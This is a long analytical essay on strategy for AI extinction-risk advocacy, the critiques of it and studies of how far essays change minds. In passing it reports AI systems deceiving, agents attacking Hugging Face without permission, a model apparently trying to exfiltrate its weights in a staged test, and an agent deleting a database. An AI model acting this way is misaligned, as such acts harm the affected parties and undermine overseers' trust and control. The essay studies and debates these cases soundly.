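Some campaigners think they have little choice but to start from everyday worries. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that these worries may be what gets existential risk discussed in politics at all. It quotes Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First, who says people feel these things now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet". He may be right, but a campaign would have to ask people to find out.

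### Using one worry to win support for another

A campaigner who mainly fears extinction but talks to parents only about chatbots may seem to be using those parents. Leicht thinks people would see a movement built this way as "astroturfed", or manufactured by professionals to look spontaneous, and he fears this would discredit the genuine public support that already exists. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* imagines a woman who warns the world about an approaching asteroid and, between appearances, posts about zoning reform. People would start to wonder how real the asteroid was. The essay is mainly about causes unrelated to AI, such as housing. Its argument therefore applies less to jobs and chatbots, which involve the same AI companies, than to a campaigner who suddenly takes an interest in a town's water supply.

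The charge is most serious when the borrowed worry is false. Masley has spent a year and a half correcting claims about data centres, such as that every question to a chatbot uses up a bottle of water. He thinks people who repeat claims they know to be false are tricking listeners into a position those listeners might not otherwise accept. Repeating false claims would also be a poor strategy for anyone warning of extinction, because that warning already sounds extreme and depends on listeners trusting the speaker. He says he knows of no AI safety group that does this. He wants such groups to talk to opponents of data centres, and to treat them as intelligent friends who have got one question wrong.

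Starting with an everyday harm isn't dishonest in itself if the harm is real. Many people worry about both their children and the survival of humanity. A parent who supports compulsory safety tests because they worry about chatbots loses nothing if the tests do protect children, even if the campaigner had another reason for wanting them. But the parent could fairly complain if the campaigner knew the tests would do little for children.

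Campaigners can avoid most of this problem by telling people about both worries, as in the Engagious script. But some listeners will reject the second worry, as the conservatives did in July, and may then trust the speaker less about the first.

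## The case against promoting the extinction warning

People who recommend using blunt warnings, engineering examples or examples of everyday harms mostly agree that the public should take the danger of extinction from AI more seriously. Some critics think these people should stop promoting the extinction warning. They argue that it is probably wrong and leads to bad policy, that it helps AI companies sell their products, that it takes attention from harms AI is already doing, or that repeated alarms reduce the public's trust. A critic can hold any one of these views without the others, since a warning could be true and still help companies sell chatbots.

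### A technology people can control

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

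They start with how slowly organisations adopt new technology. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

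Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws and steals them. Its owner would switch it off and its makers would redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. A system has to do well at small jobs before people trust it with large ones, so one that takes orders too literally never gets the power to cause a catastrophe. A deceptive system might get that power by behaving well until it had it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, but they call it "a mere engineering problem". They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings, and that better AI also makes deception easier to detect.

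They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further evidence could show the true risk to be zero, not that it is zero. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements settled whether it was on course. An advocate of the warning could agree that the risk is speculative in this sense and still be worried, since astronomers had good reason to watch the asteroid while the figure was 2%.

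Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a precise model, like the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path, nor a record of similar events, like the past car accidents insurers can count. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat the forecasts as personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more. This is a serious objection to Shulman and Thornley's calculations, which use one philosopher's estimate of a 10% risk.

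Other critics examine the argument for extinction step by step. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) divides it into three required steps, which are an intelligence explosion, superintelligence and lethal misalignment. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the previous one has happened, should put the chance of all three at 12.5%. That is far below the near-certainty claimed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it is still an enormous risk.

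### How acting on the warning could do harm

People who fear that a superintelligence could escape have reason to want very few companies building powerful AI, under close government supervision. Governments might then license developers and ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies nonproliferation and think they would make people less safe. If thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the companies' own researchers would have enough access to study the models properly. As training became cheaper, governments would also need increasingly intrusive powers to enforce the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable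 people can reject.

Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, gives two examples. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and began a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved their software, installed fixes faster and paid people who reported flaws, while access to computers stayed unrestricted. They want similar help for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material.

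They concede that the transition to advanced AI will not be smooth by default, and that limiting access to the best models might help for a short time. But they expect open-weight models to catch up within months. They also admit that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the US government does badly. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, which is part of its appeal.

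### Two meanings of "ordinary"

Aryeh Englander also presents AI risk as an ordinary problem, but the same fault can lead him and the Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor to opposite conclusions. If an AI agent deleted a company's database, Englander would ask his listeners to imagine the same fault in a far more capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the company to restore its backup, limit what the agent can access and be slower to trust the next one. They would argue that, because of this caution, a more capable system with the same fault would never control anything vital.

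The two views also lead to different policies. Someone persuaded by Englander will probably agree with ControlAI that developers should show their models are safe before release. Narayanan and Kapoor put most of the defences outside the model. Against phishing, they would rely on email filters and staff training, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is advertising shoes or stealing passwords. A politician told that AI risk is ordinary engineering might license developers or pay for better hospital security, depending on who said it. Both sides can still support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

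### What advocates can answer

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that gradual early effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. Its author accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, but for nearly the opposite reason. Because AI is so unusual, the author thinks it especially important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks.

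Slow adoption, however, protects people only from systems that somebody has to adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a criminal can use AI to do harm without waiting for any organisation to change its habits. An AI system acting without permission can too. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which had not put them in charge of anything. But it was Hugging Face that told OpenAI about the attack, which supports the case for helping potential victims defend themselves.

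The position has also moved since 2025, when the original essay rejected the idea of a sudden leap in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and have begun to test it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the first papers that leading AI agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work, and suspect that most tests of automated research measure the wrong kind of work.

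They still think human institutions will set the pace of change. They want many kinds of defence, with alignment as only one, and say resilience "must become central". They also note that some of the industry's fiercest critics and its chief executives both assume superintelligence would overcome every social obstacle.

The two sides can't easily compromise on policy. *AI as Normal Technology* supports wider access to open models to build resilience, but admits that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. The extinction warning could lead governments to concentrate power in a few companies needlessly if the paper's predictions are right, but spreading powerful models widely could make a disaster harder to stop if they are wrong.

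### Fear as a sales pitch

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, its flaw-finding model, only to selected organisations. OpenAI's Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". On the podcast *Core Memory*, he compared it to telling people you had built a bomb and were about to drop it on them, then selling chosen customers a shelter for $100 million. According to HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*, he added that fear was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few trusted people.

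The comparison doesn't fit Anthropic's offer very well. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic gave the participants $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donated $4 million to open-source security work. Free credits can still win customers, but Altman himself conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that some very dangerous models would need a different kind of release. Within weeks, OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards, but only to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. A source quoted in Axios's *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) said that version was roughly as capable as Mythos. This suggests that the danger was real, but it doesn't show why Anthropic publicised the danger as it did.

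Three years earlier, critics had accused Altman of much the same. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* made him "Exhibit A" of what it called AI panic marketing, quoting his remark that potentially scary AI tools might not be far away. A Los Angeles Times column, *Afraid of AI?* (2023), argued that apocalyptic talk makes people want to try the product. Fear could also keep out competitors. After Altman suggested that the government license companies to train AI, Emad Mostaque, who ran the rival Stability AI, called licences "kinda a moat", according to The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all*.

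By 2026 critics were saying that extinction warnings served as marketing for the whole AI industry. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that such warnings also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Critics could point to an Anthropic commercial that seemed to imply AI might kill everyone, described in Landymore's (2026) *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. Technology leaders answer that they are only warning people about an inevitable future and that safety is a top priority, according to the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*.

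In the 1880s Thomas Edison tried to make Americans afraid of alternating current, which his rival George Westinghouse was selling. AI companies, by contrast, can benefit from fear of their own product, because they sell capability and anyone who says a model is capable enough to be dangerous is also saying it is capable. The charge that the extinction warning is marketing is therefore plausible, but it can't show that the warning is false. It also doesn't apply to everyone who gives the warning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want governments to ban the product.

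The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls AI companies' warnings "doom trolling" and asks the companies to behave like ordinary consumer businesses by explaining what their tools are good for, justifying the costs and saying that they have no intention of causing existential damage. This is good advice for executives who don't believe their own warnings. But executives who do believe them would have to hide a danger from the people it threatens, and saying they don't intend a disaster doesn't address misalignment, which nobody intends.

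Campaigners can more easily avoid the problem by relying less on executives. ControlAI suggests quoting Altman's "lights out for all of us", which some listeners take as a striking admission but others hear as an advertisement.

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply, argues that both kinds of risk deserve care. The linguist Emily Bender thinks AI companies benefit from the distraction. In remarks quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she says their claims of power draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

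If she is right, people who read about extinction might worry less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that what the groups read would differ in subject but not in style.

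Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
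| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (uncertain) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (uncertain) | +0.07 (uncertain) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (uncertain) | +0.11 (uncertain) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 looks like distraction, and it may have been due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and at the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect. The fall narrowly missed the threshold once they corrected for the number of tests, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. In Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

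*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes says more cautiously, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

Her caution makes sense, because these ratings don't measure what happens in newsrooms or legislatures. A participant could rate both dangers highly, but an editor with room for one AI story has to choose. Suppose a parliamentary committee plans to spend all ten days of its AI hearings on fraud, discrimination and jobs, then gives five of those days to loss of control after a wave of extinction warnings. Present harms lose half their time even if every member is as worried about them as before. Reading five headlines in one sitting also can't reproduce the effect of years of news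 coverage on editors, officials and research funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the Zurich result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Two events in the same week of autumn 2023 give mixed evidence on whether the extinction warning distracts from AI's present harms. Britain's AI Safety Summit gave three of its four discussions of risk to dangerous misuse, unpredictable advances and loss of control. But President Joe Biden's executive order on AI dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers as well as the most powerful models. Swoboda and colleagues examined the wider evidence and found the distraction argument largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms had not fallen and in some cases had grown. However, ChatGPT made almost every question about AI more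 prominent, and nobody can observe whether attention to present harms would have grown faster without the extinction warning.

### Crying wolf

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies kept releasing systems that didn't end the world. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo went further, saying that people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

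The history doesn't really support Guo. Some Victorian doctors thought that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers insane. In 1889, after an overhead wire electrocuted a lineman in front of a New York crowd, people demanded that companies bury their cables. Neither group feared human extinction. A closer precedent is a 2008 lawsuit claiming that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined the idea and agreed that the machine was safe. AI researchers have reached no such agreement, and some of the most cited among them are giving the warning. Still, the doctors who worried about trains were experts too, and sceptics can also point to Y2K, which many people remember as a false alarm.

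A list of failed doomsday predictions is only limited evidence against extinction warnings, because nobody would survive to record a correct one. People can learn more from warnings about smaller disasters, since some of those warnings came true.

Roose's complaint is about AI itself. Critics often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as potentially dangerous, but OpenAI was worried about misinformation and similar misuse, not extinction. Advocates reply that their opponents rarely cite a specific prediction of catastrophe that failed. The 2023 open letter asking for a pause gave no date for a disaster. Hinton said that year that AI might surpass people within 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043. This is a fair defence, but it won't reassure someone who wants to check the warning before then.

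Advocates have sometimes made the charge easier to believe. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Meta had probably already passed that level with Llama 2, which it let people download freely, and no catastrophe followed. The public may mistake such a proposal for a failed prediction, though it only called for caution. In late 2024 a popular account on X announced that Anthropic had caught its model Claude trying to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. The post left out that researchers had set up the situation as an experiment, and one of them tried to correct the impression it gave.

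An alarm can be worth raising even if it will probably prove false. Suppose losing the flock is 100 times as bad as a wasted trip to the field. The villagers should then go whenever the chance of a wolf is above about 1%. But suppose that ten false alarms also cut the chance that they will come next time from 90% to 40%. When a wolf does arrive, the expected loss is then equivalent to 60 wasted trips instead of 10. Each false alarm has added 5 trips to that loss, besides the wasted trip itself, so the boy should call only if the chance of a wolf is above about 6%. Nobody knows how much each false alarm about AI reduces trust, so campaigners can't use this calculation to decide how often to raise the alarm.

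They disagree about what to do in the meantime. Some want forecasters to stress their uncertainty and advocates to present every proposed rule as a precaution against a possible disaster, not a certain one. Others think governments never act urgently on language like that. Campaigners against nuclear war have kept an audience for decades without the war they feared, which suggests that people can keep listening to a warning even when the disaster hasn't happened. But those campaigners could point to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and people warning about superintelligence have no comparable event.

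## How far an essay, article or argument changes minds

Tests since 2016 suggest that one essay, article or argument moves readers only a little on average. Campaigners who publish warnings about extinction and critics who want them to stop both assume that such writing changes many more minds. A few published figures are much larger, mostly because of how the researchers asked their questions.

### Four essays and a placebo in 2016

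The oldest of these tests is dated, since it took place six years before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander recruited readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, and reported the outcome in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. He divided more than 3,000 of them into five groups by the last digit of their birth date, which is nearly as good as random assignment because that digit is unrelated to people's opinions of AI. Four groups each read a different essay about AI risk: a popular introduction from the blog Wait But Why, a draft by Alexander himself, an essay by Lyle Cantor or one by Michael Cohen. The fifth group read a placebo, a piece by Sean Carroll on whether we live in a computer simulation.

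Alexander removed the authors' names, and two-thirds of readers said they had no idea who had written their essay. Seventy per cent said they finished it. Everyone then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10.

Average concern was 0.5 points higher after reading than before. The four essays did not differ reliably from each other, but they all did better than the placebo. The gap between essay readers and placebo readers would be a better estimate of the essays' effect, but Alexander showed it only in a chart. All five groups ended with averages between 5 and 6, so no essay can have beaten the placebo by more than a point.

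The average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one reader in six moved three points and the rest didn't move at all. Some of Alexander's readers did move three points or more.

Alexander also asked about the separate steps of the argument. On the same ten-point scale, people's rating of how likely human-level AI was before 2100 rose from 5.7 to 5.9. Their rating of how likely it was to become superintelligent within a year rose from 4.8 to 5.2, and of how likely a superintelligence was to turn hostile from 6.4 to 6.8. He concluded that the weak points were whether human-level AI would come this century and whether it would then improve suddenly. The experiment has dated most on the first point, because forecasters now argue about whether such AI will come in 2027 or around 2050. One reader found four people in the data who gave the top score to human-level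 AI arriving, turning hostile and winning, but rated their own concern at 1 or 2.

### Politeness and missing readers

One commenter suspected that people had been polite. The essay readers could tell that someone was trying to persuade them, and might have become more willing to agree without being more convinced. The commenter asked whether the result would hold up if someone "less beloved" ran the experiment. This is a good question, because the participants were all fans of the experimenter.

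Alexander had expected part of this problem, so he gave only about half the participants a test beforehand. People who had already written down a number would know which number to raise. The two halves had similar results. He also thought the placebo was less obvious than it seemed, since readers kept telling him things like "I don't understand what this essay has to do with AI risk". But neither point rules out politeness, because people can be generous to an essay even if they haven't answered the questions before.

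Surveying readers again a month later is a better check, since politeness should wear off. About two-thirds of the effect remained, and all four essay groups were still ahead of the placebo group. However, another commenter noted that 3,627 people had filled in the first survey and only 2,347 the second, and wondered whether those who disliked the subject had skipped the second. Alexander replied that the original rise happened within the first session, so dropout could not have caused it.

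That is right about the 0.5, but dropout could still have inflated the follow-up result. Suppose 100 people finish an essay with an average concern of 5.7. If the 35 who never return averaged 5.3, the 65 who do return averaged 5.9. Average concern would then look 0.2 points higher at follow-up even though nobody had changed their mind. This would mislead only if it happened more in the essay groups than in the placebo group, and Alexander did not give the dropout for each group. At least one person missed the second survey simply because he didn't read the blog very often.

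The participants were also unusually familiar with the debate already. Only about 2% had never heard of it. Among the 38% who were only a little familiar with it, the rise was 0.8 points, which Alexander did not consider very different from the overall 0.5. The newcomers in Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience also moved more than the experts, but neither study is much evidence about people who would never choose to read or hear about AI risk.

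### Articles and videos in 2022 and 2023

Alexia Georgiadis tested news articles and videos that ordinary people might come across. In December 2022 she ran ten surveys for the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce existential risks. Each survey showed one item to 50 American or Dutch adults. The items included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning, a video of Elon Musk, a short explainer from Vox and articles from the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

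Georgiadis also asked people, before and after, to list three events that might cause human extinction in that time. She counted a person's awareness as raised if they ranked AI higher the second time, or added it after leaving it out the first time. On average, 40% did so, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the item.

These surveys had no control group, so nobody knows what the same people would have answered after reading about something else. The list answers are especially easy to shift, because someone who has just read that AI could cause extinction, and is then asked what could cause it, may write "AI" much as they would answer a comprehension question. The surveys also counted only shifts toward AI, and recorded anyone who moved AI down the list or dropped it as showing no effect. This probably made little difference, because more than 90% of people hadn't mentioned AI at the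 start, so few could drop it.

Georgiadis did not measure how long the effect lasted. The summary cites earlier research suggesting that about half of such effects persist. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum also raised a problem with the participants, who came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. One wrote that, without adjustment, a sample of Prolific users is quite liberal and educated, and that 74% had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

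In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people for each and no control group. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by about 11 percentage points among people who read Eliezer Yudkowsky's blunt TIME article, and by about 4 among those who read a different TIME article or one from Fox News. The median moved less for four of the items than for the other three, so very large jumps by a few people may have produced much of the average rise.

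Views can also change without any help from researchers. Before reading or watching anything, 12.3% of people in the second round named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 6.9% in the first round in December. The groups aren't strictly comparable, because only the first included Dutch people, but the release of ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed may well explain the increase.

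### Eleven short arguments

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes a 2024 test of individual arguments. The group asked members of the American public how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. It then showed each person one of eleven short arguments and asked again. About 570 people took part over four rounds, 500 of them in the main one.

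In the main round, estimates rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points (written as 1.3% in the original report), from 24% to roughly 25.3%. About 65% of people gave the same answer twice, 20% went up and 15% went down. In a group of 500, that is about 100 people going up and 75 going down. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their answers were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would still occur in about one in 15 such tests. The evidence that the arguments raised estimates at all is therefore fairly weak.

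One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Two of the real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising people's estimates of the risk, and the decoy ranked third when people rated how compelling they found each argument. A reader on LessWrong suggested that people may have rated it as an argument about music, which it makes quite convincingly, and not as a reason to fear extinction.

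The answer format also affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimate much more often, in both directions, probably because it is hard to select the same number twice. Estimates from people who chose between ranges were lower from the start, and AI Impacts suspected that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer feel more acceptable. If the answer format can shift estimates noticeably, an average rise of 1.3 points is hard to interpret.

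In one of the stranger answers, a participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to zero. AI Impacts calls the project a "small and scrappy poll" and did not check it carefully for errors, so the numbers are best treated as rough.

### Asking people how much they have changed

The largest figure in this literature comes from a pilot study that Noah Wilson described in *Effective AI Outreach* in early 2025. Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts about AI risk and asked whether it had changed their concern about catastrophe. The survey took about three minutes on average, and 79% said they were now more concerned.

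Wilson writes in his summary that 80% became more supportive of regulating AI, but he gives 81% in his results section. The separate answers he lists add up to 80%. He also says that 20 people read each text, but some of his percentages are impossible with 20 people, since 32% of 20 is 6.4. They fit 25 people exactly. The extra five for each text, 20 in all, were friends and family he had recruited for a trial run, and they would have had more reason than strangers to please him.

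A more serious problem is that Wilson never measured anyone's concern before they read. He relied on readers to report how their concern had changed, which people do badly. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, give an example from a 2017 Alabama election in which several women accused the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, of sexual misconduct against them when they were minors. A pollster asked voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him, and 29% said more likely. Hardly any of these voters can have warmed to Moore because of the allegations, and they were probably using the question to say that they supported him anyway.

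Psychologists call this response substitution, because people replace the question they were asked with one they would prefer to answer. Graham and Coppock tested the explanation by letting some people state their opinion before asking how much it had changed. These people exaggerated the change much less. A later note, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, corrects four small mistakes but does not change the conclusion.

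In Wilson's survey, someone who had worried about AI for years could tick "much more concerned" to express that worry, even if the text had taught them nothing. The answer options also encouraged reports of more concern. Three of the five were for more concern and only one was for less, so a person answering at random would have reported more concern 60% of the time.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people what they think now and what they would have thought without the new information, then subtracting one answer from the other. People's guesses about themselves can still be wrong, but in these experiments the results came closer to those of a randomised trial than when people were asked directly how much they had changed. The polling company SurveyMonkey tried both methods when a new coronavirus variant appeared. Asked directly about change, 39% of people said they were more concerned.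 With the two-step method, the figure was 17%. We cannot assume the same reduction applies to Wilson's 79%, but the gap is a reason not to read that figure as the share of people his texts persuaded.

### Randomised studies published since 2025

Hoes and Gilardi have the best evidence that reading about existential risk changes what people think, though they set out to test whether it distracts from other harms. In their randomised trials, headlines about catastrophe raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In one trial they also asked the question on a ten-point scale, where the effect was 0.31 points. That is a much smaller part of the scale, and it could have been due to chance once they allowed for the number of tests.

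The control group doesn't rule out a demand effect, because its members read no headlines and so had fewer clues about what the researchers were looking for. Headlines are also a weak test of an argument, because they report that somebody fears a catastrophe without explaining how it might happen.

AI specialists seem harder to persuade. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 people with research or professional experience in AI to read one of four passages. One, by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, summarised the fears about misalignment. Another, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was a vivid scenario of the near future. A third, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, was a well-known warning mainly about technologies other than AI. The control group read a Wired article about AI that did not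 discuss existential risk. Participants rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading. The passages did not significantly change their beliefs.

Field had fewer than 30 people for each passage, so he could have detected only a large effect. He emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied, so the respondents may mostly have been people who already had a view. Before they read anything, more than three-quarters of the respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which left less room to persuade them.

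Field also found that the experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least worried, and suggests that communicators should begin by explaining those ideas. Alexander had seen the same pattern among his readers in 2016, but his explanation was that people who already think AI risk is important have a reason to study it. Both explanations may be partly true. The passages Field handed out give no support to the idea that learning about AI safety makes people more worried, although a single short reading teaches people little.

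Other recent experiments varied something other than the argument that AI could cause extinction. Social Change Lab's British trial compared different harms from AI, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared more and less human-like descriptions of it. Nobody appears to have published a large randomised trial since 2025 in which people read full-length arguments for and against the extinction warning and were surveyed again weeks later. Alexander's experiment is flawed, but it is still the closest to that design.

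### The results side by side

| Study | People | Control group | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex, 2016 | More than 3,000 blog readers | Read an unrelated essay | Concern, 1–10 | +0.5 from before to after; about two-thirds left after a month |
| Existential Risk Observatory, December 2022 | 500 Americans and Dutch | None | Chance of extinction from AI | 13.5% to 20.3% |
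| Existential Risk Observatory, April 2023 | 350 Americans | None | Concern, 0–10; chance of extinction from AI | +0.7 to +1.5; about +4 to +11 percentage points |
| AI Impacts, 2024, main round | 500 Americans | Read an argument about music | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | +1.3 percentage points |
| Wilson, 2025 | 100 Americans | None | Their own change in concern | 79% "more concerned" |
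| Field, 2025 | 111 AI specialists | Read an article about other AI news | Agreement with nine statements | No significant change |
| Hoes and Gilardi, 2025 | 7,800 Americans in two studies | Read no headlines | AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 and +0.25 |
| Kestin and Soares, 2026 | 89 people at a Harvard event | None | Chance of extinction or disempowerment | Median 50% to 70% |

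The most dramatic results, from Wilson and the Harvard event, come from studies without a control group, as do the rises of 1.5 points in concern and 11 percentage points in the estimated chance of extinction. Without a control group, researchers credit the text with everything that pushes answers upwards, including participants' wish to be agreeable. Wilson's method also introduces response substitution.

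The pattern is less clear when each change is measured as a share of its scale. A rise of 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 10 is about 6% of the range. Georgiadis's 6.8 percentage points are about 7%, and so is the larger of Hoes and Gilardi's effects, although theirs came from a randomised trial with a control group. The smallest rise, about 1%, is the one AI Impacts found by asking the same people twice. Some of the variation must come from the questions, since it is easier to accept that AI is capable of terrible things than to raise one's estimate of the chance that they will happen. The material also differed, since AI Impacts showed people a short argument while Alexander's readers had a long essay.

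Reading one text typically moves people by between nothing and a tenth of the scale. Even a small shift may be worth having, because a newspaper article can reach millions of people, and moving each of them half a point would noticeably change public opinion if the effect lasted. But one essay won't lead the average reader to join a protest.

### Why nobody can name the best text

No study that randomly assigned people to different texts proved that one case for the extinction warning persuades better than another. Most of these studies were too small to tell whether the texts work equally well.

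Researchers can work out in advance how many people they need. They divide the smallest difference they care about by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, the number of people needed in each group is about 16 divided by the square of the result. *The As-If Machine* (2026), which tested ways of making distant policy risks feel closer, aimed for 300 people in each group to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations. The formula gives 302 (16 divided by 0.23 squared).

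Alexander had about 725 people in each group, which by the same rule was enough to detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, or almost 0.4 points on his ten-point scale if the standard deviation was 2.5. If one essay had been 50% more persuasive than another, raising concern by 0.6 points instead of 0.4, he would probably have missed the difference. Wilson had 25 people for each text and could reliably have detected only a difference of at least 0.8 standard deviations, which is bigger than the effect of the essays in any of the better studies. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points on Alexander's scale would take about 10,000 people for each text.

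The published rankings of arguments are therefore mostly noise and, as expected, they disagree. AI Impacts found that an argument from expert opinion did worst of eleven, but in Wilson's pilot the text about experts' fears came second of four at raising concern. A reader pointed out a possible explanation for AI Impacts' result. Participants read that experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and those who had started with a higher estimate might have lowered it to match.

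Wilson's and AI Impacts' results both hint that arguments about people losing control may persuade more than arguments about what an AI would want. Wilson's most successful text was a story in which people gradually lose control of AI, and his least successful explained how an AI might take its goals literally and seek power to achieve them. AI Impacts' best arguments were about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, with people misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about AI as a new species or a rival agent did less well. This fits the advice some LessWrong writers gave to put human folly at the centre of the story. But about 45 people saw each of AI Impacts' arguments, and if two-thirds of them didn't change their minds, each argument's place in the ranking depended on about 16 people.

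Trippenbach and colleagues found clear differences between their themes, but they had people compare sentences side by side. That method is much more sensitive to preferences than asking separate groups how worried they are.

Longer pieces don't seem to persuade much better than short ones. Lyle Cantor pointed out that his essay was about a fifth as long as the others in Alexander's experiment and did only slightly worse on the day. Its effect faded more than the others' over the month, though Alexander attributed this to chance. The Existential Risk Observatory, by contrast, found that longer articles raised awareness more, but it compared different articles from different outlets, so something other than length may explain the result.

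### When readers also see the other side

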